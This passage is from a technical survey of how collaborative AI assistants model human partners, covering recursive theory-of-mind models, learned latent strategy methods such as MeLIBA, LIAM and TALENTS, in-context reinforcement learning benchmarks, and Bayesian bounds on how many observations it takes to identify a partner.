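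The trust game is closer to collaboration, because both players can gain by cooperating. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return. In *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, Ray, King-Casas and colleagues (2008) classified 200 players using a model of players' nested reasoning and concern for fairness. When they tested the model on simulated players, it misclassified almost all the selfish level-1 trustees as level 2.

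In *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) fitted only levels 0 and 2 for investors and levels 0 and 1 for trustees, because investors at levels 0 and 1 behave identically in their investor-trustee game, as do trustees at levels 1 and 2. Their levels are numbered one lower than in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's scheme, so their level 0 corresponds to that scheme's level 1. They also sampled possible futures instead of searching all of them, which made planning two rounds ahead about 200 times faster and allowed them to model players who plan seven rounds ahead.

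Hula and colleagues applied the model to 195 pairs of players. Investors showed lower levels of reasoning with a trustee they had briefly met than with an anonymous one, and the researchers suggest that people who have met think less about being deceived. If so, people may reason less deeply about a familiar teammate than about a stranger in a competitive game. The model predicted choices only moderately well. Its average score was equivalent to giving the player's actual choice a probability of about 31%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options.

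*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger recent study, found deeper reasoning. It had 553 people play variants of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Its model starts with a level-0 player who tends to repeat recent moves, and each higher level responds to the one below. Some participants played 40 rounds against each of three programs, at levels 0, 1 and 2. For 79% of these participants, the highest level of reasoning fitted by the model was level 3, which is enough to beat a level-2 opponent. About 78% identified the level of the program they were facing. Participants scored above chance against every program, but their scores fell as the programs became more sophisticated.

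This kind of reasoning is unusually easy and worthwhile in a game with three moves and a clear reason to outwit the opponent, but even in such games people often do something simpler. *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* describes a study of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Many children and adults appeared to reason about their opponent's mind, but a strategy of reacting to the previous round best fit the choices of many others.

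### Is the depth worth its cost?

One argument against deep nesting is that each level multiplies the computation while its benefit shrinks. Hula and colleagues cite a common estimate that the number of reasoning steps people take follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 1.5. An assistant can model partners up to one level below its own, so a level-1 assistant would cover 22% of people, a level-2 assistant 56%, a level-3 assistant 81% and a level-4 assistant 93%. With ten models per level, each added level requires ten times as much computation as the one before.

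Computation may also be better used to plan further ahead than to reason at a higher level about the partner. In simulations by Hula and colleagues, a level-2 investor who planned only two rounds ahead played a level-1 trustee who planned seven. The investor could in principle have recognized the trustee's strategy of returning generous amounts early and exploiting the trust later, but the trustee exploited the investor for almost the whole game.

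Defenders of I-POMDPs can reply that these models don't need many levels. In simulations of competitive games, reasoning about another player's reasoning helped, but a third step and beyond added little. Where two levels produce the same behaviour, as they do in the trust game, the assistant doesn't need to tell them apart. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, argue for going past the first level when the setting is hard to predict.

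Instead of representing nested beliefs, the assistant could model its partner as a type that reacts to the assistant's past actions, as Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest. Hula and colleagues accept that a large enough set of such types could reproduce the behaviour in the trust game. They prefer explicit levels because a few settings, such as concern for fairness and how far a player plans, then generate complex behaviour that has a psychological meaning. Explicit beliefs also help in the onion example, where an assistant that knows what the cook has seen can predict a reaction it has never observed.

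The evidence supports modeling a collaborator with one or two levels of recursive reasoning better than it supports a deep hierarchy. But that evidence comes mainly from competitive games and the trust game, and none of these experiments included an assistant that used its model to help a person.

A partner who models the assistant may also act to change what the assistant believes. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* points out that most methods for inferring goals assume that people act as if nobody were watching. A cook who knows the assistant is watching might hold up an onion to show what they are about to do. A level-1 assistant would treat this as a wasted step, since its model of the cook has no beliefs about the assistant. A level-2 assistant would do the same, because the cook in its model expects the assistant to treat the cook's actions as noise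 and so has no reason to signal. An assistant needs to be at level 3 to recognise the signal, because the cook in its model can then expect the assistant to draw conclusions from the cook's actions.

### Faster approximations

Recent methods keep the nesting shallow or do most of the computation in advance. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) uses a single planning tree for both agents. The assistant predicts the partner's action from its estimate of their beliefs, infers what that action suggests about the world, and updates both sets of beliefs before looking further ahead. *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) extends Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's approach so that a program can construct the nested beliefs level by level.

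*NestRL* (2026) avoids the explicit update during the task. It trains policies one level at a time, pairing each new policy with a fixed set of partners from the level below. The policy isn't told which partner it has, so a neural network learns to summarise the interaction as a latent vector, and the policy chooses its actions based on that vector and the current observation. This takes much less computation during play than running nested particle filters. However, the summary reflects only the kinds of partner in training, and the assistant no longer has a separate estimate of what its partner believes.

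## Strategy spaces learned from data

The approaches so far need someone to describe the partner in advance, whether as a type, a reward or a set of goals and beliefs. This is hard when the partner is a person, because human types vary widely and nobody can look up which type a given person is (Rahman, Carlucho et al., 2023, *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*). Exact updates are also slow, and working out the best way to act while still learning about a partner is intractable in all but the smallest tasks (Zintgraf, Devlin et al., 2021, *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning*).

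A neural network can learn both the candidate strategies and how to infer which one a partner is using. Researchers collect games with many different partners and train the network to predict each partner's next action. As with Laidlaw and Dragan's transformer, most of the computation happens before the task. During the task, the network predicts the partner's next action from the history in a single pass, without changing its weights.

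### Why a network trained to predict learns Bayes' rule

Suppose a designer simulates 1,000 games, half with the onion cook and half with the dish cook from the first section, and trains a network to forecast each trip from the trips before it. The onion cook starts with an onion in 400 games and the dish cook in 100. The second trip is also for an onion in 320 + 20 = 340 of those 500 games, or 68%. A network that learns this frequency makes the same forecast as Bayes' rule, even though the designer never gave it the information that there were two cooks.

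The argument works for any mix of partners. Training minimises cross-entropy, the score that Laidlaw and Dragan used for predictions, here added up over each game. Let *h* be the history up to a step, including the current situation, let *q* be the network's forecast and let *p* be the true distribution of the next action among training games with that history. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t\log q(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]=\text{constant}+\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

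The constant doesn't depend on the network, and the KL divergence is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Each training game has one partner, so *p* is an average of the partners' policies, weighted by each partner's probability given the history. This average is the Bayesian predictive distribution, with the mix of partners in training as the prior.

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) set out this account, and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) gives the same posterior-weighted average for a fully trained model. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes the result as a Bayes-optimal prediction algorithm that runs in the network's activations. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the account on prediction problems and on bandit tasks, where an agent chooses among options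 with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for this result: some setting of the network's weights must produce the Bayesian forecast, and training must find that setting. The network also needs a memory of the partner's earlier actions. When the number of recorded games is limited, the network with the lowest loss reproduces the frequencies in those recordings, which may differ from the frequencies in the wider population.

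The training mix matters most for an assistant that will work with people. If a partner fetches a tomato, which neither simulated cook ever does, the posterior under Bayes' rule is undefined because every candidate gave that action a probability of zero. The network still outputs a forecast, but its training did not determine what that forecast should be.

### MeLIBA, LIAM and graph-based policy learning

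Three earlier systems learned to represent partners as latent vectors. They differ in what the assistant can observe and what the network is trained to predict.

| System | What it infers | From what | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | A distribution over latent vectors | The full state, everyone's actions and its own reward | The partner's future actions |
| LIAM | One latent vector | Its own observations and actions | What the partner observes and does |
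| Graph-based policy learning | One vector for each teammate | The state over time | Teammates' actions and the assistant's reward |

MeLIBA, by Zintgraf and colleagues, comes closest to an explicit posterior. Part of its latent vector describes the partner's lasting character, and the rest describes a "mental state" that can change at every step. The belief is a normal distribution over each number in this vector. At each step in training, the network predicts the partner's remaining actions in the game, and a KL penalty discourages large changes from the previous belief. The assistant's policy receives the means and variances, so it can act differently when it is unsure.

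The first test of MeLIBA was 13 rounds of the Game of Chicken, in which each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves. There were three types of opponent, which swerved after the assistant had swerved once, twice or three times in a row. MeLIBA used one number to represent the opponent's character and another to represent its changing mental state. The first came to differ between the three types, and the second reflected the number of swerves. A version without the mental state failed to learn the game.

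In the second test, a cooperative game called Treasure Hunt, two players carried coloured coins to matching banks. The scripted partner collected one colour, collected the other or alternated between them. MeLIBA scored about 10 points, compared with 7.7 for an agent that had a memory but wasn't trained to predict its partner, and 1.3 for a policy that couldn't adapt. Zintgraf and colleagues could partly read the partner's type from the memory of the agent that scored 7.7, so that agent may have picked up the information without learning how to use it. The agents had met every type of test partner in training.

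Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the assistant can see its partner's actions. Their system, LIAM, learns to reconstruct what the partner sees and does from the assistant's own observations and actions. After training, the assistant keeps only the part that produces the latent vector.

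In one task, each of two players had to reach the landmark of their own colour but could see only the other player's colour, and the two could exchange messages. After ten steps, LIAM's vector revealed the partner's action and the assistant's own colour more than 90% of the time. The assistant had learned its colour by sending messages and watching how the partner reacted. In one game it set off towards the wrong landmark, then turned back when the partner's further reactions contradicted its guess.

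LIAM's vector isn't a probability distribution. Papoudakis and colleagues tried a version that used a distribution, but it scored lower, which they attribute to an overly strict KL penalty. The method also requires the partner's actions to affect what the assistant observes. Otherwise, the network can learn only an average of the partners it trained with. The main tests, like MeLIBA's, paired the assistant with its training partners, which in LIAM's case were ten fixed policies for each task.

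Rahman and colleagues developed graph-based policy learning for teams whose members come and go. A recurrent network keeps a type vector for each teammate, creating it when the teammate arrives and deleting it when they leave. The network learns these vectors without type labels, by learning to predict teammates' actions and the reward that follows from everyone's actions together. The reward estimate is a sum of terms for single members and for pairs, so it works for a team of any size. To choose an action, the assistant averages this estimate over what its teammates are likely to do.

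One study compared several ways to track teammates that the assistant can't see. Particle methods, which are related to the filters used for I-POMDPs, kept better track of who was there. But assistants using learned summaries earned more reward, because the particles represented the rest of the scene and the teammates' actions less accurately.

*JaxAHT* (2026) tested MeLIBA and LIAM more strictly, tuning both and comparing them with an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that had no separate partner model. The test partners were new to all three and included policies based on human play. MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two in Overcooked. Partner modelling helped little or not at all in level-based foraging, and MeLIBA and LIAM both did markedly worse than the ordinary agent in a small version of the card game Hanabi.

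The researchers' explanation is that Overcooked partners take on complementary roles, so the best response varies sharply between partners. When it varies less, an ordinary agent may learn all it needs about its partner from reward alone, and the extra prediction task can interfere with earning points.

### How TALENTS learns and uses its strategies

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* describes TALENTS, which reduces a learned strategy space to a short list of strategies. It is built in four stages, without human data.

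The first stage uses a variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that learns to compress data with a decoder network that learns to produce an output from the compressed form. The encoder reads 50 steps of an agent's play and outputs a normal distribution over a latent vector of eight numbers. The decoder uses that vector and the current situation to predict the agent's next 50 actions. Predicting so far ahead pushes the vector toward representing what the agent is trying to do. For each agent population, the training data were 500 to 700 lengthy games between artificial agents.

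Next, the researchers grouped the latent vectors into clusters, each representing a strategy. They chose the number of clusters using a standard measure of how well separated the clusters are, which gave 11 in the open kitchen.

They then trained one assistant, the "cooperator", to work with all the clusters. For each practice game, the program picks a cluster, draws a latent vector from it and uses the decoder to play the partner. The cooperator receives the cluster's identity as an input that raises or lowers its tendency to choose each of 27 high-level actions, so it can learn a different response to each strategy.

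The cooperator does not know which cluster a new partner belongs to, so the decoder predicts the partner's next action once for each cluster. Clusters that gave the actual action a higher probability gain weight, much as they would under Bayes' rule. A "fixed-share" step then returns some weight to all clusters so that the cooperator can switch clusters later. The cooperator acts on the cluster with the most weight and, unlike MeLIBA, ignores how close the second-highest weight is.

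### TALENTS with simulated partners

The test kitchens were harder than the original Overcooked ones, with two recipes, three cooking stations, order timers and bonuses for fast delivery. The researchers compared TALENTS with two other assistants, GAMMA and a best-response baseline (BR). GAMMA also trains with partners from a generative model, but doesn't sort them into clusters or receive a cluster as input. BR trains directly with the original population.

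The comparison was repeated with three training populations. The table shows average scores for the population whose agents had different preferences, such as liking or avoiding washing plates. The 12 test partners were new agents of the same general kind.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | BR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

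TALENTS also had the highest average in the first three kitchens with both other training populations. Some leads were uncertain. In Ring, for example, its 7-point lead over BR in the table is smaller than the standard error of either average.

In Forced Coordination, BR did best with all three populations. Neither cook can finish a dish alone in this kitchen, so an assistant that practises with a poor partner gets almost no reward and has little to learn from. The variety of partners that TALENTS draws from its generative model helped in the other kitchens but hurt here, because many of those partners were poor. TALENTS also samples more often the partners its assistant is doing badly with, which made the problem worse.

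In a preliminary comparison averaged over the kitchens, TALENTS scored 606. E3T, which trains with a partly random copy of itself and predicts its partner's actions, scored 549. PACE, which earns extra reward for actions that help identify the partner, scored 313. The researchers suggest that PACE adapts well over several games but too slowly within one.

Another test varied the number of clusters. The assistant scored 866 with 11 clusters and 651 with one, where it had nothing to infer. That gap suggests distinguishing between strategies helps a good deal. But the score didn't rise steadily with the number of clusters, since it was 620 with four and 649 with 16. An assistant can apparently lose the whole benefit if the clusters divide the strategies badly.

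The researchers also replaced the partner halfway through a 2,400-step game with one that had different preferences. A version of TALENTS without the fixed-share step failed to switch its estimate to the new partner and earned less in the second half, while the full version recovered.

### TALENTS with people

The researchers recruited 119 people online. Each played three four-minute games in the open, hallway or Forced Coordination kitchen, one with each assistant, in random order. The assistants acted at roughly human speed. After each game, the players rated their workload, the team's fluency and coordination, their trust in the assistant and their satisfaction.

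The researchers excluded games by inactive players and survey answers from people who failed attention checks. The degrees of freedom in their statistical tests, which depend on the number of people, imply that about 86 players remained in the comparison of scores and 64 in the comparison of ratings. Those 64 are only a little more than half of the original sample.

The assistants' scores differed significantly, F(2,166) = 5.76, *p* = .003, and TALENTS scored higher than the other two. Ratings of fluency, F(2,122) = 4.31, *p* = .02, and trust, F(2,122) = 3.23, *p* = .04, also differed. TALENTS was rated significantly higher than BR on both, but the reported tests don't show an advantage over GAMMA.

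This is good evidence that an assistant trained only with artificial partners can work well with people. It is weaker evidence that the inference helps, because nobody played with a version of TALENTS that kept to one cluster.

### Leaving the inference to a transformer

In-context reinforcement learning is a more general approach that uses no latent vector or clusters. A network receives its history of observations, actions and rewards as input, and should improve as the history grows while its weights stay fixed. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lets an assistant adapt to new partners.

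Ordinary reinforcement learning agents first trained with 80 artificial partners, which produced 1.2 billion recorded steps. The 150 million steps with the clearest progress became the training data for transformers. The two main training methods were Algorithm Distillation (AD) and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT). AD trains a transformer to copy an agent's actions over its whole course from beginner to expert, so that the transformer might learn to improve in the same way. DPT trains it to predict the expert's next action from some earlier play with a partner. If this works, the transformer in effect recognises the partner and plays the best response.

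The test partners followed hand-written rules and typically chose different actions from the training partners in more than half of situations. They fell into four families, ranging from cooks who contributed little to cooks who could do nearly everything themselves. Each assistant played 100 episodes with each partner and could see only a 5 × 5 area of the kitchen. The table gives average scores, including those of an assistant trained on the same recordings to maximise reward.

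| Test | AD | DPT | Trained for reward | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The scores behind these averages differ widely between kitchens. In one of the six familiar kitchens, AD scored −7.9 and DPT −15.9, while random actions scored zero. Wrong deliveries lose points there, so an assistant that acts confidently on a wrong inference scores lower than one that achieves nothing. Without that kitchen, the averages would be 11.3 for AD, 12.0 for DPT and 8.9 for random actions.

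The partner also determined much of the score. In four of the familiar kitchens, the most capable partners earned 35 to 40 points with a random assistant and 40 with a trained one. With the least capable partners, the trained assistants scored zero in the same kitchens.

More telling than the averages is that scores stayed flat over the 100 episodes. The last 20 were hardly better than the first 20. Jing and colleagues tried several remedies:

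- Showing the assistant its partner's actions raised AD's average with new partners from 8.1 to 9.0, but lowered it in new kitchens from 2.6 to −0.5.
- Extending the history to as many as 10,000 steps helped in some cases, but not enough to change the result in the hardest ones.
- Larger transformers scored slightly higher and still didn't improve during play.
- A recurrent network in place of the transformer made little difference.

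They conclude that the models fail to carry out the Bayesian inference needed to identify a partner. Results with the hand-written partners alone wouldn't support this conclusion, because the theory's guarantees don't cover partners outside the training mix. But the assistants also adapted very little to new partners produced by reinforcement learning, which were much closer to that mix. Either training didn't find the Bayesian solution or the recordings didn't contain the information needed for it.

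The recordings are a plausible cause in AD's case. AD copies a learner that trained in 1,024 games at once, but each recording follows only one game and keeps only the first 100 of every 400 steps. The recordings therefore omit most of the experience behind the improvement that the transformer is supposed to reproduce.

A network's scores may also stay flat because it recognises its partner but doesn't know how to respond, as may have happened to the agent with a memory in Treasure Hunt. Testing the network's predictions and actions separately would help to distinguish this from a failure to learn about the partner.

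### People unlike the training partners

TALENTS argues that an assistant that feeds a partner's recent play into an encoder can go wrong when the partner acts unlike anyone in the training data, as people often do. The encoder may then produce a misleading latent vector, so the assistant responds to a strategy the partner isn't following, or to a vector unlike any it was trained with.

TALENTS uses the encoder only in training. During play, it compares the decoder's predictions for each cluster with what the partner did, so the cooperator always responds to a strategy it has practised with. According to the paper, with a truly new partner, the cooperator will do no worse than its response to the closest strategy it knows.

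This answer helps but is overstated. The decoder is also a network trained on artificial play, and people may create situations that were absent from its training data. The mathematical guarantee covers errors in predicting actions, not points lost by the team. For example, suppose a cook chops like one cluster and delivers like another. If chopping takes up most of the shift, the first cluster will fit best, and the assistant will be unprepared for the deliveries. The TALENTS paper says that its method can truly generalise only to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data.

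A second answer is to make the training partners more like people. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest learning the prior from human recordings through imitation, and the TALENTS paper notes that its autoencoder could use human games too. This makes human behaviour more familiar to the network, but again requires recording people in each new task.

*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes an agent that does not explicitly estimate its partner. A recurrent network selects among learned skills based on the play so far, and an extra reward during training keeps the skills distinct. In Overcooked, the agent did better than the methods it was compared with when paired with unseen simulated partners, a human proxy and real people. But the network is trained with artificial partners and then has to respond to human play, so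 the objection applies to it as well.

It is unclear how serious the problem is in practice. The transformer that Laidlaw and Dragan trained on simulated cooks predicted the actions of recorded human players almost as well as behaviour cloning did, so a network that takes a partner's history directly as input doesn't always fail on human play. The TALENTS experiments don't compare choosing a cluster with feeding the partner's play into the same encoder, so they don't resolve the question either.

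## How many observations it takes to identify a partner

An assistant has to learn enough about its partner before the task ends, whichever candidate policies it starts with. A household robot might have an hour with someone, and an Overcooked player has a few minutes. We assume for now that the partner follows one fixed policy, which is among the candidates.

### Evidence per action

In the first section, each onion trip multiplied the odds on the onion cook by four, and each dish trip divided them by four. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If π* is the partner's true policy and π is a rival, the log odds after *t* actions are

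$$\ln\frac{P(\pi^*\mid h_t)}{P(\pi\mid h_t)}=\ln\frac{P(\pi^*)}{P(\pi)}+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

The first term on the right comes from the priors, and each action then adds one term to the sum. Because the partner follows π*, the average size of that term in situation *s* is

$$\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

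Each observed action raises the log odds of the partner's true policy over a rival policy by an average amount equal to the KL divergence between the two policies in that situation. The divergence is zero if both policies give the same action probabilities there and positive otherwise, so on average the evidence never favours the rival.

For the two cooks, each onion trip adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, to the log odds that the partner is the onion cook, and each dish trip subtracts the same amount. The onion cook fetches onions on 80% of trips, so if the partner is the onion cook, the average gain is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.83 nats per trip. Raising the odds from even to 99 to 1 requires ln 99, or 4.6 nats, which is about six trips. The table shows how the number of trips changes with the prior and with the difference between the cooks.

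| Shares of onion trips | Starting probability of the true cook | Nats per trip | Nats needed | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 1 in 2 | 0.83 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 80% and 20% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.83 | 11.5 | 14 |
| 55% and 45% | 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 230 |
| 80% and 20%, but alike on nine trips in ten | 1 in 2 | 0.083 | 4.6 | 55 |

A poor prior adds few observations. Halving the true cook's starting probability raises the evidence needed by about 0.7 nats, which is less than one extra trip provides. Similarity between the candidates matters far more. Shrinking the gap between the cooks from 60 percentage points to 10 makes identification take about 40 times as long. One of Carroll and colleagues' recordings lasts 1,200 time steps, so it would have room for 230 trips only if each took about five steps.

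The typical odds on the true cook grow by a factor of about 2.3 per trip, so the rival's probability shrinks exponentially. *Distributed Learning for Cooperative Inference* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe, 2017) proves a similar result for a network of observers who each see part of the evidence and exchange beliefs with their neighbours. The network slows them down at first, but then they all learn at the same exponential rate. Two robots watching a cook from different corners of a kitchen could therefore pool what they learn.

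### Lucky and unlucky runs

The numbers in the table are averages. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) instead treats the number of observations still needed as a probability distribution. This distribution is easy to work out for the two cooks.

If the odds start even, they pass 99 to 1 once onion trips outnumber dish trips by four, because a lead of three gives only 64 to 1. When the partner is an onion cook, the odds reach that point within four trips 41% of the time, within six trips 67% of the time and within ten trips 90% of the time. The average is 6.7 trips, slightly above the table's figure because the odds move in jumps. About 6% of onion cooks would need more than 12 trips.

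An unlucky run can also mislead the assistant. There is a 1 in 256 chance that dish trips will at some point outnumber the others by four, which would make the assistant more than 99% sure of the wrong cook. Further trips would correct the mistake, but by then the assistant might have acted on it.

The rate also depends on which candidate is the true one, because a strict habit takes longer to confirm than to rule out. Suppose a strict cook always fetches onions, while a flexible cook fetches onions or dishes with equal probability. If the partner is the strict cook, each trip doubles the odds in favor of that candidate, so it takes seven trips to go from even odds to more than 99 to 1. If the partner is the flexible cook, the first dish trip rules out the strict cook, and that takes two trips on average.

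With more than two candidates, the assistant gathers evidence against each rival at a different rate, and the rival most like the true policy takes longest to rule out. Ten very different cooks are easy to tell apart. But if the list includes one cook who fetches onions on 80% of trips and another who does so on 79%, the assistant will need over 10,000 trips to tell those two apart. It will hardly ever need to, because its forecasts for them are almost the same.

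### A limit on total prediction error

An assistant that only wants good forecasts can use a different guarantee, which holds however similar the candidates are. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives it in a few steps. Let *w* be the prior probability of the true policy. The assistant's probability for a whole sequence of actions is an average over the candidates, and the true policy contributes a share *w* of that average. The assistant therefore gives any sequence at least *w* times its true probability, so

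$$\ln\frac{\text{true probability of the sequence}}{\text{assistant's probability of the sequence}}\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is a sum with one term per action. Averaged over what the partner might do, each term is the KL divergence between the partner's true action probabilities and the assistant's forecast. If *q*ₜ is the forecast for action *t*, this gives

$$\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q_t\big)\Big]\;\le\;\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

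The limit on the total is the same for ten actions and for a million, so the forecasts have to become accurate, or the total would exceed it. For equally likely candidates, the limit is 0.69 nats with two candidates, 2.3 with ten and 6.9 with a thousand.

For the two cooks, the expected errors are:

| Trip | Error of this forecast, in nats | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
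| 3 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| No limit on trips | – | 0.69 |

The first three forecasts account for about 60% of all the error the assistant will ever make.

Hutter also gives a limit on bad decisions. Suppose the assistant has to guess each trip in advance. If it knew its partner was the onion cook, it would guess "onion" every time and be wrong on about 20 of 100 trips. Under Hutter's formula, an assistant that starts undecided averages at most 32 wrong guesses over the same 100 trips. In this example it does much better, averaging less than one mistake more than if it had known its partner from the start, however long the two work together.

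These guarantees limit the expected total error, so a particular assistant could exceed the limit, though the chance is small. Hutter cites a result for the squared Hellinger distance, a related measure of error, showing that the probability of exceeding the limit by an amount *c* falls exponentially with *c*. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) proves similar bounds for KL divergence.

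The guarantee does not limit when the errors occur. If two cooks behave identically until the oven breaks, the assistant will learn nothing before then about which one it is working with, and may forecast badly just when it matters.

### When the candidates vary continuously

A designer could let the share of onion trips be any number from 0 to 1 instead of choosing between 80% and 20%. No single value then has a positive prior probability, so the limit above no longer applies and the total error keeps growing, though slowly.

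After *n* observations, an assistant can usually estimate a number to within about 1/√*n*. Only the candidates within that distance of the truth still predict well, and with *d* unknown numbers they make up a fraction of the prior that shrinks like *n*^(−*d*/2). Using that fraction in place of *w* gives a total error of roughly

$$\frac{d}{2}\ln n+\text{constant}$$

The constant depends on how much weight the prior puts near the true values and on how sensitive the action probabilities are to those values. Hutter's version of this result requires the model to meet some smoothness conditions. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) proves a comparable result for observations that depend on each other and whose probabilities change over time. Modelling a partner requires this extension because a cook's next action depends on what has already happened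 in the kitchen.

If every share of onion trips is equally likely beforehand and the true share is 80%, the total error averages 1.8 nats over 100 trips and about 3 nats over 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of trips adds about 1.15 nats per unknown number. With only ten possible shares, all equally likely beforehand, the total error would be at most 2.3 nats if the true share was one of them.

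The extra prediction error per action still falls towards zero, so having one unknown number to learn adds little error. The BPD's base measure is harder to learn because it has thousands of unknown numbers, five for each situation in Overcooked, and each must be learned separately. The reward term and the preference for consistent behaviour reduce the error by making some policies much more likely than others from the start. A model based on goals and beliefs has few unknowns, so it can learn from fewer actions if its account of the partner is right.

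### Networks and rare partners

A learned predictor has a further source of error, because real training never quite reaches the Bayesian forecast. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much this matters. Let η be the amount by which the network's average loss over a whole sequence exceeds the lowest possible loss. For a partner who makes up a share *w* of the training mix, the total error can then be as large as a small constant times

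$$\ln\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}$$

If η is only 0.01 nats, the second term is 10 nats for a type of partner found in one training game in a thousand. This is more than the maximum error under exact inference, which is 6.9 nats.

This can happen because training barely penalises mistakes in games that rarely occur. If one cook in a thousand starts by fetching a tomato, and the network guesses at random after any tomato trip, its average loss would hardly change. But with that cook, the network would guess at random for the rest of the game.

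Li and Teng also prove that the extra error is only about η when averaged over the training mix. A model can therefore have a low average loss and still make very poor forecasts for an unusual person. Designers can reduce this risk by adding training games with the rare types they care about. If no partner is more than *C* times as common in use as in training, the bound on average error grows with ln *C* + *C*η instead of η/*w*.

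### Predicting without identifying

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who update their beliefs in this way learn to predict each other in an infinitely repeated game. The proof requires, roughly, that the players give some probability to everything that can actually happen. If they also act in their own best interests, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

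Albrecht and colleagues extended the result to tasks in which actions change the state of the world. They add an imaginary player whose moves are the chance events, turning the task into a repeated game of the kind that Kalai and Lehrer studied. If the partner keeps one type from the assistant's list, then after some point the assistant's probability for any course the task can take is within, say, 1% of the true probability. The theorem gives no bound on how long it takes to reach that point. Albrecht and colleagues note that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz had proved a related result for I-POMDPs in 2006.

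The condition on beliefs can be hard to meet when both players are learning. Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, describe very simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. An assistant whose partner is also working out a best response can't assume convergence, because its list of hypotheses would have to include the partner's way of learning.

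Even when its forecasts become correct, the assistant may not know which candidate is true. Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the partner is one of two types, and both play action C as long as the assistant does. Each time the assistant plays the other action, D, one type has a 10% chance of switching to D permanently, and the other has a 50% chance. In a kitchen, D might mean taking over the cook's favourite pot.

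Suppose the two types are equally likely. If the assistant plays D once and the partner switches to D immediately, the odds on the 50% type rise to five to one, or a probability of 83%. Both types play only D from then on, so further observations don't change the odds. The assistant can predict every remaining move perfectly, even though it will never be certain of the partner's type.

An assistant that always plays C also makes perfect forecasts, but it doesn't know how risky playing D would be. The theorem and the limit on total error cover only the situations that result from the assistant's actual actions. To choose an action, though, the assistant has to predict how the partner would react to the alternatives, including ones it has never tried, so perfect forecasts so far don't guarantee that it chooses well.

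### Ten candidates in 78 games

Albrecht and colleagues tested how much the prior matters in practice, using all 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In 21 of these games, both players have the same favourite outcome. HBA controlled one player and had ten candidate types for the other, including the true one. The candidates were evolved decision trees or neural networks like those described earlier, or players who try to lead or follow a set sequence of moves.

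The researchers repeated each game ten times against each kind of partner. One kind followed a randomly generated type for 100 rounds. The others built a simple statistical model of HBA's choices and played for 10,000 rounds in the games where they had a reason to respond to HBA.

HBA often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases after fewer than 20. Three to five rounds is close to the minimum possible, because with two actions, one observation can provide at most ln 2 nats of information on average, and telling ten equally likely types apart takes ln 10 nats, or at least 3.3 rounds.

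The choice of prior often made a statistically significant difference to payoffs in the long run, although one might expect it to hardly matter over 100 rounds, let alone 10,000. This happened with every class of types, opponents and games.

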